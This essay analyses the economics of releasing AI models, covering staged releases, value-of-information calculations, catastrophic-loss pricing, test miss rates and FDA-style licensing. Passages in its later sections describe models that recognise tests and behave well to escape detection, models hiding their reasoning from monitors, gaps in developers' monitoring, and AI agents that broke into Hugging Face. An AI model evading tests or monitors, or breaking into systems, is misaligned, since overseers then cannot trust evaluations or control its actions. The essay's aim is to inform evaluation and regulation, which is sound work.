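The small release beats both alternatives if $s$ is above 68% when use can be stopped, or above 37% when it can't. Being unable to stop use strengthens the case for starting small because it makes full release much worse. If $s$ is below a third, the small release is only a loss, since even a period without visible harm would not justify a larger one.

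The result also depends on the initial probability that the model is harmless. If that probability is 70%, full release makes an average profit of £5 million in the first period and also provides the evidence. A small release is then never the best option if use can stop, but it is the best option if use can't stop and $s$ is above 56%.

Gans assumes that releasing AI to 5% of users has a 5% chance of exposing harm, which makes such a release worthless in the first example. In his model with permanent adoption, equal periods and no discounting, it is best to release AI first either to no one or to at least 41% of users. Yet his *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That may be good advice, but only if a small release reveals much more about harm than Gans assumes, as it does in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

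Guerreiro and colleagues dismiss testing too quickly when release is permanent. They represent permanence by giving the second period no weight, which makes a test pointless because there is no later decision for it to inform. But even if the first 5% can never stop, the regulator can still protect the other 95%, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Their treatment of permanence does fit published model weights, because a developer cannot publish them to only 5% of the world.

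### Hip implants and slow evidence

Medical devices often resemble the right-hand column. In 2010, DePuy recalled its ASR artificial hip, which about 93,000 patients worldwide had received. Data from a British joint replacement registry had shown that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Surgeons could stop using the implant at once, but patients who already had one could have it removed only through more surgery.

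A much smaller first release would have exposed this problem. Among 500 patients, about 60 would have needed another operation within five years, compared with perhaps 15 for a good implant. A registry would almost certainly have shown that difference, so $s$ would have been close to one.

But detecting the fault would still have taken years. Implanting more hips in the first year would have given more patients a bad one without showing any sooner how the hips performed in the fifth. Gans's argument for early adoption fails for harms like this, because detecting them takes both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for side effects that appear only after enough time has passed, so it is a better guide to devices, and may also be a better guide to how chatbots affect children's learning.

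### Can the use of AI stay small?

A company that hosts a model can limit the number of accounts, but it has to do so from the start because demand can grow very fast. Gans notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Limiting a model to particular sectors is harder. A regulator can inspect hospitals and courts, but a person can ask a general-purpose chatbot for a recipe and then for medical advice.

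Limiting a release to a few users may also fail to limit the harm. In all the models above, damage grows with use, so a small test does little damage. That is reasonable for an implant, but one malicious user of an AI model, or one badly isolated test like OpenAI's in July 2026, can harm people who never used the model. Suppose a single user among the first 5% could do the whole £50 million of damage. The first period would then lose £24 million on average, and even a release certain to expose the harm would lose £14 million overall, so waiting would be better.

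The evidence from a small release can also go out of date, like the results of the laboratory trial of novices. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies decide whether to adopt AI. In it, an expensive pilot project may be worth little if the company learns only about one AI model or a temporary interface.

### Does small-scale use reveal large-scale harms?

For harms that strike users separately, the answer depends on how common they are. If a model injures one user in $m$, the chance that at least one of $n$ users is injured is

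$$s = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n$$

With a million eventual users, a 5% release covers 50,000 people. That gives the 68% chance required in the example if the model injures at least one user in about 43,000 and somebody notices the injury and traces it to the model. That chance rises steeply at first as users are added and then flattens, so Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption about the first users is roughly right for such harms.

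A thinly spread release of AI to 5% of people would miss most of the harms that depend on how many people use it. Teachers can keep setting essays if one student in twenty has a chatbot, but if every student has one, schools may have to change how they assess everybody, and employers may stop trusting the grades. Gans argues that laboratories miss these effects too. A better experiment would give AI to everybody in one town or school district and compare it with similar places, though even that would not show the effect on a national job market.

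The choice of first users matters as well as their number. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems. When both sides get each new model at once, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 between GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview, while the defenders end up only slightly better off. Releasing a model to defenders first leaves attackers one generation behind. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview worked this way, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of their kind of test. However, the release could reveal little about misuse because its partners were carefully chosen.

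A lack of visible harm from one model is also weaker evidence about a more capable successor than about the model itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the pause some public figures had called for in 2023 seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A pause in 2023 might still have been a mistake, but three years without significant harm from weaker models were poor evidence about agents capable of such a break-in.

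### Do developers bear the losses?

In the example, suppose the developer collects the whole £20 million benefit as revenue and pays for a share of any damage. If it pays less than 80%, it expects a profit from releasing the model to everybody at once. If it pays less than 40%, it would keep selling the model even after learning that it was harmful, so no evidence could change its decision. A developer that paid for all the damage but put the probability of harm at 10% would also release the model to everybody.

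Limited liability makes this worse. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer cannot pay more than its revenue. The developer in the example would then break even in the bad case and make £20 million in the good one, so it would have no financial reason to be careful. Insurance could spread some large losses, but they note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

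Developers lose something when their models cause harm, as OpenAI did when it suspended some of its training. But they are unlikely to bear anything close to 80% of the damage from a serious incident, and the worst harms would exceed what any company could pay. Heavier liability can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

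A limit on the number of users avoids both problems because it works regardless of what the developer expects to pay. In the example, a regulator that allowed only a 5% release would get the small test even if the developer wanted to sell to everybody. Choosing the limit is difficult, however, because it requires estimates of the benefit, the damage and $s$. The regulator can also adjust the limit only in response to evidence it has seen. A developer that learns of harm from its own records and doesn't report it could therefore get permission to expand when the regulator would have ordered it to stop if it had known.

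## Valuing information when the loss could be catastrophic

A regulator that wants to limit a model's first users, or to decide whether a test is worth running, has to quantify the harm the model might do. Drug appraisers can count QALYs, but there is no agreed unit for the harm from an AI model that might help to start a pandemic or escape its developer's control. The choice of figure matters because a large enough loss can make an imperfect test worthless, however much benefit the model might bring.

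### A price for the risk of extinction

Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. They infer it from people's choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly what American agencies use.

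Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a value of $10 million per life to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP.

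In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for $\eta$, 1% for $\delta$ and 180 for $V$, which give 1.8% of GDP.

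The fuller version starts from a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. In ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

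These results seem to contain a unit error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one year when it compares them with a life worth 180 years of consumption. When both are measured in years, the best spending at a 1% risk is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The 15.8% figure would be right for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure for a risk of 5%.

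Jones's case for heavy spending therefore depends on a higher risk than the paper assumes. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. But someone who thinks the risk is 1% can't use the model to justify spending several per cent of GDP without assuming that safety work is more effective.

The average over the simulations is also limited because Jones found the best spending for each set of assumptions and then averaged the answers, as if a government would know which assumptions were true. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better the government would do if it knew, and Jones does not calculate it.

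The price is also open to doubt, because economists infer it from small risks to a few people at a time, and it may not hold for a risk to everyone at once. It covers only deaths, so it excludes disasters that leave people alive but permanently without control over their own societies. Appraisers also can't price each catastrophe separately and add up the results. Martin and Pindyck (2015), as summarised by the American Economic Association, argue that a society that had just removed the threat of catastrophic climate change would pay less to deflect asteroids, because it would have become more willing to accept other risks.

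AI could also save lives, which would add to the benefits in the comparison. In an earlier model by Jones, quite large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced ordinary mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of that model, allows for economic growth without AI and finds that this weakens the case for taking high risks, because refusing AI then means giving up less. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. That option matters because, as the angina treatment showed, comparing adopting now with never adopting leaves out the possibility of adopting later.

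### Should the price include people not yet born?

Jones's main results count only people alive today. When he adds an equal number of future people, each with twice as much life ahead of them, the best spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Some philosophers would add trillions of people. Even one trillion is about 125 times the present population, so counting that many would make extinction more than a hundred times as bad.

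Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument implies governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices, a policy that a democratic government could not adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

A regulator has good reason to leave future people out of its main calculation, because their number is close to arbitrary and would outweigh everything else in the sum. But leaving them out treats the death of everybody as only slightly worse than the death of 99% of people, even though humanity could recover from the latter. The regulator could report the result both ways. If a release fails even when only living people count, the regulator doesn't need to decide whether to count future people.

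### Valuing research without a price

Some decisions can be made without putting a price on a catastrophe. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) calculates the value of perfect information about global catastrophic risks in terms of cost-effectiveness, the amount of risk reduction that a given sum buys. The paper illustrates the method with the risk of impacts from two types of near-Earth object.

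Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on AI safety. Spending it on better monitoring would certainly reduce the chance of a disaster by 10 in a million. Spending it on a new safeguard would reduce the chance by either 30 in a million or nothing, with equal probability. The safeguard's average reduction is 15 in a million, so the government should choose it. If the government could first learn whether the safeguard worked, it would buy monitoring if it didn't, and the average reduction would rise to 20 in a million. It could then give up a quarter of its budget and still do as well as before, so the information is worth up to £25 million, which can be calculated without knowing the cost of the disaster.

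This works because both options produce the same thing, a lower chance of the same disaster. A regulator can't use it to decide whether a model should be released, because a release brings benefits of a different kind, and comparing those with the risk requires a price. Barrett's approach is therefore better suited to an AI safety institute dividing up its research budget.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, leaves out both the decision and the price. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI, and the interviews produced 75. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each answer and what they would believe after learning it. The final outcome, as worded in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), was whether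 AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

A question scores highly if its likely answers would change the final forecast a lot. By this measure, the average question that came from the interviews and would resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This is decent evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions. But the scores come from only eight people's guesses about their own future beliefs, and nobody can check the final forecasts for decades.

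McCaslin and colleagues call their measure the value of information, but it differs from the one used in drug appraisal. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, and the answer to a question has a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 5.5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.5%. If the regulator allows a release whenever the risk is below 2%, the higher estimate would change its decision. If its limit is 0.1%, it will refuse the release either way, so the answer has no value to the regulator, however far the forecast moves. The study's scores can therefore help a regulator decide what to ask, but the regulator still has to check whether any answer would change its decision.

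### Why a larger loss does not make research more valuable

The prospect of a huge loss might seem to make research hugely valuable. For a decision to release or refuse a model, it doesn't. Suppose the model brings a benefit $B$ if it is safe and a loss $L$ if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is $p$. Refusing it brings nothing. A regulator with perfect information would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth $(1-p)B$ on average. Without information, the regulator gets the better of refusing, worth zero, and releasing, worth $(1-p)B - pL$. The difference is

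$$\text{EVPI} = (1-p)B - \max\big[0,\ (1-p)B - pL\big] = \min\big[(1-p)B,\ pL\big]$$

While $L$ is small, the regulator releases the model, and perfect information is worth the expected loss it would prevent, $pL$. Once $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)B$, the regulator refuses the model. Refusal already prevents the loss, so perfect information is worth only $(1-p)B$, the expected benefit of releasing a safe model that would otherwise be refused.

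Suppose an AI model has a benefit of £100 million and a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. If the loss would be £10 billion, the expected loss is £10 million, so the regulator allows the release, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £10 million. If the loss would be £1 trillion, the expected loss is £1 billion, so the regulator refuses, and EVPI is £99.9 million. EVPI stays at £99.9 million even if the loss would be £100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

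The ceiling holds only if refusal is safe. If both choices can end in catastrophe, information becomes more valuable as the catastrophe gets worse. Suppose there is also a one-in-2,000 chance that refusing the model allows a disaster of the same size, for instance because the model would have found a flaw in the power grid before attackers did. With a loss of £1 trillion, the regulator still refuses, but refusal now costs an expected £500 million and EVPI rises to about £600 million. With a loss of £100 trillion, EVPI is about £50 billion.

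### How accurate a test has to be

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, and a dangerous one passes with probability $m$, the miss rate. Among models that pass, releasing is worthwhile only if the benefit from the safe ones exceeds the loss from the dangerous ones that slipped through:

$$(1-p)B > p\,m\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m < \frac{(1-p)B}{pL}$$

With the same benefit and probability, the test is useful only if it misses fewer than about 10% of dangerous models when the loss is £1 trillion, and fewer than about 0.1% when it is £100 trillion. If it misses more, the regulator will refuse the model even after a pass, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is zero.

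| Miss rate | Chance of danger after a pass | EVSI, £1 trillion loss | EVSI, £100 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | £49.9m | £0 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | £89.9m | £0 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 2 million | £99.4m | £49.9m |
| 0% | None | £99.9m | £99.9m |

A test that misses 20% of dangerous models provides some information, since a pass makes danger only a fifth as likely. It is still worthless for this decision, because the regulator would refuse even a model that passed. A one in 5,000 chance of losing £1 trillion is an expected loss of £200 million, which exceeds the £100 million benefit of release. If the possible loss were £10 billion, the same test would be worth £8 million, because the regulator would otherwise release the model untested and the test would stop four in five dangerous models. A weak test can therefore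 be useful when the regulator would otherwise approve release, but not when only strong evidence could justify approval.

False alarms matter much less than misses. If the test with a 5% miss rate also failed one safe model in five, its value with a £1 trillion loss would fall by £20 million. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 7% would lower the value by the same amount. When the possible loss is very large, testers should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

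Several weak tests could together be as good as a strong one if their mistakes were independent. Three tests that each miss 10% of dangerous models would then together miss only 0.1%. But the tests may make the same mistakes. If one dangerous model in 100 could recognise when it was being tested and behave well throughout, no number of behavioural tests would bring the miss rate below 1%.

Measuring the miss rate also requires dangerous models to try the test on. On Claxton's view of uncertainty, the decision should rest on the average estimate, whether or not it is statistically significant. If every miss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, and the test then caught all of $n$ dangerous models, the average estimate would be $1/(n+2)$. The test would have to catch nine dangerous models without a miss to bring the estimate below 10%, and about 1,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

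### What present tests can rule out

Among developers' accounts of such risks from their own models that outsiders have reviewed at length, Anthropic's is the most detailed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other dangers, misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and would object to. According to an outside summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

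In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluator METR, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. This was mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

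Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. An independent body with a right to publish would have been a better reviewer, but a company's veto is more likely to make a review too kind than too harsh, so the criticisms are fairly credible.

The reviewers were reassured about $p$, the chance that these particular models could cause a catastrophe, but not about $m$, the chance that the tests would miss a dangerous model. That reassurance would not carry over to a more capable model, which would lack the main protection they relied on. A regulator would then need tests with a known and very low miss rate, and the review gives no such rate. Given the doubts about whether a method would notice a higher risk at all, there is little basis for concluding that it misses fewer than one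 dangerous model in ten, let alone one in 1,000.

Anthropic states its conclusions in words, for example that one serious kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, the remaining risk is 0.4%. If each such failure cost £1 trillion, a £100 million benefit would justify a risk of at most 0.01%, and the remaining risk would be 40 times that limit. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 100,000, the risk is well within the limit. A regulator can't tell from the wording which probability Anthropic means.

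Anthropic's claims also depend on one another. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at hiding what they do, because much of the evidence comes from reading the models' reasoning and watching their behaviour. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mistakes in the findings are therefore not independent, and a long list of reassuring findings may be worth little more than one.

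There is a little evidence about how often real searches miss things. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

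The first search therefore missed one incident in four, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%. The sample is tiny, and the rate applies to incidents, not to dangerous models. The search did not cover the overlooked records, so a better detector would not have helped. The outside summary of the risk report describes a similar failure, an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that the company had not noticed earlier.

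Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with a perfect detector. If a dangerous model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Reducing the miss rate to 10% takes 2.3 million runs, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 million. Developers can run tests on that scale, as Anthropic's wider search suggests, but they can't easily make the tests resemble every situation in which the model might misbehave, or be sure that the model doesn't detect the difference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats both as open problems for the company's standard tests, which it supplements with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

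*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a different approach at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Its researchers hope to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure from the structure of a model's learned algorithm, without first observing a failure in a test. If this worked, it could provide the very low error rates that the calculation requires. Several main parts of this research programme have not yet been built.

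### Losses with no upper limit

We have so far treated the possible loss as a fixed amount. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman considered the case where nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. An analyst with limited data about how widely outcomes vary can't rule out that they vary far more than the data suggest. The probability of extreme outcomes then falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

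Weitzman combined this with the common economic assumption that losing a pound hurts people more the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In the model, the harm from worse and worse outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected harm is infinite. This implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything it has now for a little more security in the worst cases. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

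If the theorem were applied to the release of an AI model, every imperfect test would be worthless. A test might miss only one dangerous model in a billion, but a billionth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so the regulator would refuse the model even if it passed. EVPI would still be only £99.9 million.

William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that people would pay any amount to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman knew that a limit would make the answer finite, but he worried that the answer would then depend on a limit nobody knows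 how to choose.

A small example shows that both sides have a point. Suppose a dangerous model does at least £10 billion of damage, and the chance that the damage exceeds any given amount halves each time the amount doubles. If the damage has no limit, its average is infinite. If it is limited to £1 trillion, the average is about £56 billion. The model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss is £56 million, and the regulator should release the model if it is worth £100 million. If the limit is £100 trillion, the expected loss rises to £102 million, and the regulator should refuse.

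Losses above £1 trillion, which have a one in 100,000 chance in this example, change the decision. No data could settle whether that probability is right. But raising the limit a hundredfold less than doubles the average loss, and even with the higher limit, a test that misses half of all dangerous models would be worth about £49 million. The very strict 0.1% requirement applies when a dangerous model would usually cause the worst loss, not whenever it conceivably could.

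Deaths at least have a natural maximum if only living people count. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. A model that brought $100 billion of benefit would then be worth releasing only if its chance of killing everyone was below about one in 800,000. The $10 million figure is American and too high for most of the world, but even a quarter of it would raise the limit only to about one in 200,000.

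### When experts disagree about the probability

Few people would claim to know a probability to within one in 800,000. Estimates of the chance that AI kills all humans vary widely. A researcher at Anthropic put it above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%.

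These forecasts cover all AI over many years. A 10% risk spread evenly over 500 releases would be about 0.02% per release, but the risk is almost certainly uneven, and a few of the most capable models might account for most of it. A regulator therefore can't get $p$ for one model by dividing a forecast by the number of releases.

People who disagree about $p$ will also disagree about whether a test is worth running. The table uses a benefit of £100 million, a loss of £1 trillion, and a test that passes every safe model and misses 20% of dangerous ones.

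| Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Release | £8m |
| 0.01% | Refuse, but only just | £80m |
| 0.1% | Refuse | £0 |
| 10% | Refuse | £0 |

The test is most valuable to someone who is close to indifferent between the options, so two experts may agree completely about its accuracy even if the more worried one calls it useless and the other thinks it is worth a few million pounds.

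One response is to average the experts' probabilities. If half of them say 0.001% and half say 10%, the average is about 5%, so the regulator refuses release and the relaxed half have almost no influence. This follows from expected value, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever gives the highest estimate. Finding out which group was right would be worth £45 million on average, because the regulator could release the model if it was the relaxed group. The test on its own is worth nothing at 5%. Questions like those in the conditional-trees study could help settle the disagreement, provided that the two groups agree beforehand on which answers would count against them.

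### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a maximum probability for a catastrophe instead of putting a monetary value on it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The executive is stricter about large accidents, and regards one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

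A limit like this is easier to agree on than a price, because people can accept the same limit for different reasons. It also stops a developer from justifying a high risk with an optimistic estimate of the benefits. But the limit still implies a price for the disaster, and that price rises with the model's benefit. If the benefit is £100 million, refusing every model with a risk above one in a million amounts to valuing the disaster at £100 trillion. If the benefit were a hundred times larger, the same limit would imply a price a hundred times higher.

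A limit still requires accurate tests, with the same error rates as before. To bring a risk of one in 1,000 down to one in 10,000, a test can miss at most about 10% of dangerous models, and to bring it down to one in a million, at most about 0.1%. A limit on each release also doesn't cap the total risk. Fifty releases in a year at one in 10,000 each add up to a risk of about 0.5%, so the regulator would have to limit the yearly total and divide it among developers.

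A stricter rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Refusing a safe model wastes £100 million and releasing a dangerous one loses £1 trillion, so a regulator following this rule would always refuse, even if the chance of danger was one in a trillion. This rule is too cautious for a technology with large benefits, although it may be reasonable for a single irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a model that nobody has tested.

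AI developers mostly set thresholds for a model's abilities rather than for the probability of a disaster, because abilities are easier to measure. These thresholds can give a warning while the risk is still low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models' ability to automate AI research was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

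A false alarm like this is tolerable if it only triggers more study, and by the arithmetic, false alarms are better than misses. The danger is that a developer responds by moving the threshold. Anthropic's report lists revised definitions of two of the company's thresholds, and thezvi expects developers to change or ignore any threshold that a model crosses without seeming dangerous. Some revisions will be right, since early thresholds were guesses. But a developer is most tempted to revise a threshold when a finished model has just crossed it, so someone who doesn't profit from the release should have to approve the change.

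## Proposals to make approval or evidence a condition of release

Many people who want an outside body to approve AI releases take as their model the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to take a licence away. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes him among several supporters of the idea. But the FDA does not do what NICE does, so an "FDA for AI" would not by itself introduce NICE's methods.

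### Licensing, appraisal and research are separate jobs

In medicine, separate institutions do three jobs. A licensing body such as the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, without considering its price. An HTA body such as NICE advises a payer on whether the health gain is worth the money. A public research funder pays for studies that companies have little reason to run, as Britain's National Institute for Health Research did for the angina treatment.

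These institutions can disagree. In June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed a protein from patients' brains, although nobody had clearly shown that this slowed their decline. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in approved trials, which turned the FDA's approval for general use into something close to "only in research". Few people ever received the drug, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

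| Job | In medicine | Nearest counterpart in AI | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | FDA | The EU's AI Office, US government testers | A rule that developers need approval before release |
| Advising a payer | NICE | Government buyers, insurers | Influence over most sales |
| Funding research | National Institute for Health Research | Government AI institutes, charities, developers | Independent money on a comparable scale |

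NICE has power over drug companies because it influences what the NHS pays for. A company that NICE turns down loses most of its British market, so it has a strong reason to cut its price or produce better evidence. No buyer of AI has that power, because millions of people and businesses pay for their own subscriptions. Even a single buyer would have the wrong incentives, because it may never meet the people the model harms, while the NHS looks after the patients who take the drugs it buys.

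AI Now points out that American insurers and doctors act as a second check when the FDA has not been strict enough, because they can refuse to cover or recommend a drug. An insurer could similarly cover only businesses whose AI models had passed certain tests. Major insurers have instead been trying to exclude AI from their policies, which gives a business no reason to prefer a well-tested model.

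Payment does give a health system leverage when it buys AI for medical use, and health economists have begun to adapt their methods to such AI. Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* that the right approach depends on what the AI does. A product that extends clinicians' expertise may lower costs but lead to overuse, and one that automates their work may save time but erode their skills. This is HTA for medical products and does not cover the risks of frontier models. The closest work to a value-of-information appraisal of those risks includes Barrett's method for research on global catastrophes and the model of limited testing by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. Neither is a procedure for appraising models one by one, the way NICE appraises drugs.

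### What an AI licence would cover

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. Since 1962 companies have needed the FDA's approval, and have had to show that the drug works.

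*Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts this history, proposes a similar system for AI, modelled mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results and set the terms of release.

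Fixing the requirements before the results arrive makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. Starting the process before training also covers models that a company uses only in-house, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But *Certified Safe* lists serious obstacles. A company might use a model internally without permission. The regulator has to write a complete list of requirements, and somebody has to invent a reliable test for each. The computing threshold may catch the wrong models, and the process may slow American developers down.

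Testing is probably the hardest part of these proposals. AI regulators can't check their tests against a record of catastrophes the way aviation regulators can check theirs against decades of accidents. Nobody has shown that present tests are accurate enough to justify a release when the possible loss is very large. A certificate based on inadequate tests could do harm by making customers and officials more confident than the evidence justifies.

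Researchers who have studied the FDA also disagree about what the regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring approval for foundation models, the general models on which companies build other products, because their risks spread to those products. It also recommends a second approval for some high-risk uses. AI Now takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular uses, where a regulator can test whether a product works. It doubts that anyone can list the possible harms of a general model in advance.

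Regulating specific uses and regulating the model itself are both justified, because they address different harms. A regulator can test a hospital's diagnostic tool for its intended purpose. But requiring approval for each use would not stop a person who wants help with a biological weapon or an AI agent that escapes from a test, because neither would apply for it. A regulator can reduce those risks only by controlling the model itself, even though tests of the model will be incomplete.

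Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that simple approval rules would fit frontier AI badly. Nobody knows the full range of harms, which can spread from one system to others, and many companies help build and use a model. They also thought it would be hard to define the product. AI Now gives the example of Walmart, which would count as an AI company if the industry included every company that develops AI for its own use. The product also keeps changing, sometimes without a change of name, so a licence would have to specify which changes need new approval.

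A drug company must show that its drug has a benefit as well as an acceptable risk, and AI Now complains that AI policy has concentrated on the risk. Developers of general-purpose models seldom make specific claims that a regulator could test, so the regulator cannot estimate how much benefit would be lost by delaying a release.

AI Now finds that the FDA has much more power before a drug goes on sale than afterwards. In 1937 the agency sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine. Approval before release is therefore most important for open-weight AI models, whose copies no inspector could collect.

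### Delay and the advantage of large companies

AI Now quotes two critics of licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call it a recipe for "technological stagnation". Officials do have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them if they approve a product that kills people but rarely notices the people who would have benefited from a product still under review. Claxton's argument that the two mistakes are equally bad applies here, and a licensing body could counter the bias by publishing an estimate of the benefits lost to each delay.

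According to *Certified Safe*, FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug. If doctors use the drug for twenty years, a ten-month review equals about 4% of that time. If a better AI model would come out after twelve months, the same review would equal 83% of the first model's useful life. The 83% figure overstates the loss if every developer faces the same review, because the better model would be delayed too. Each model would still have its twelve months of use, but users would get it ten months later than they would have without the review.

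Foreign developers might not wait. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. If American developers had to hold each finished model for ten months and Chinese developers kept their pace, people could soon download models about seven months ahead of anything an American company was allowed to sell. To prevent this, a regulator would have to finish most reviews within about three months, or reserve longer reviews for the few abilities that worried it most.

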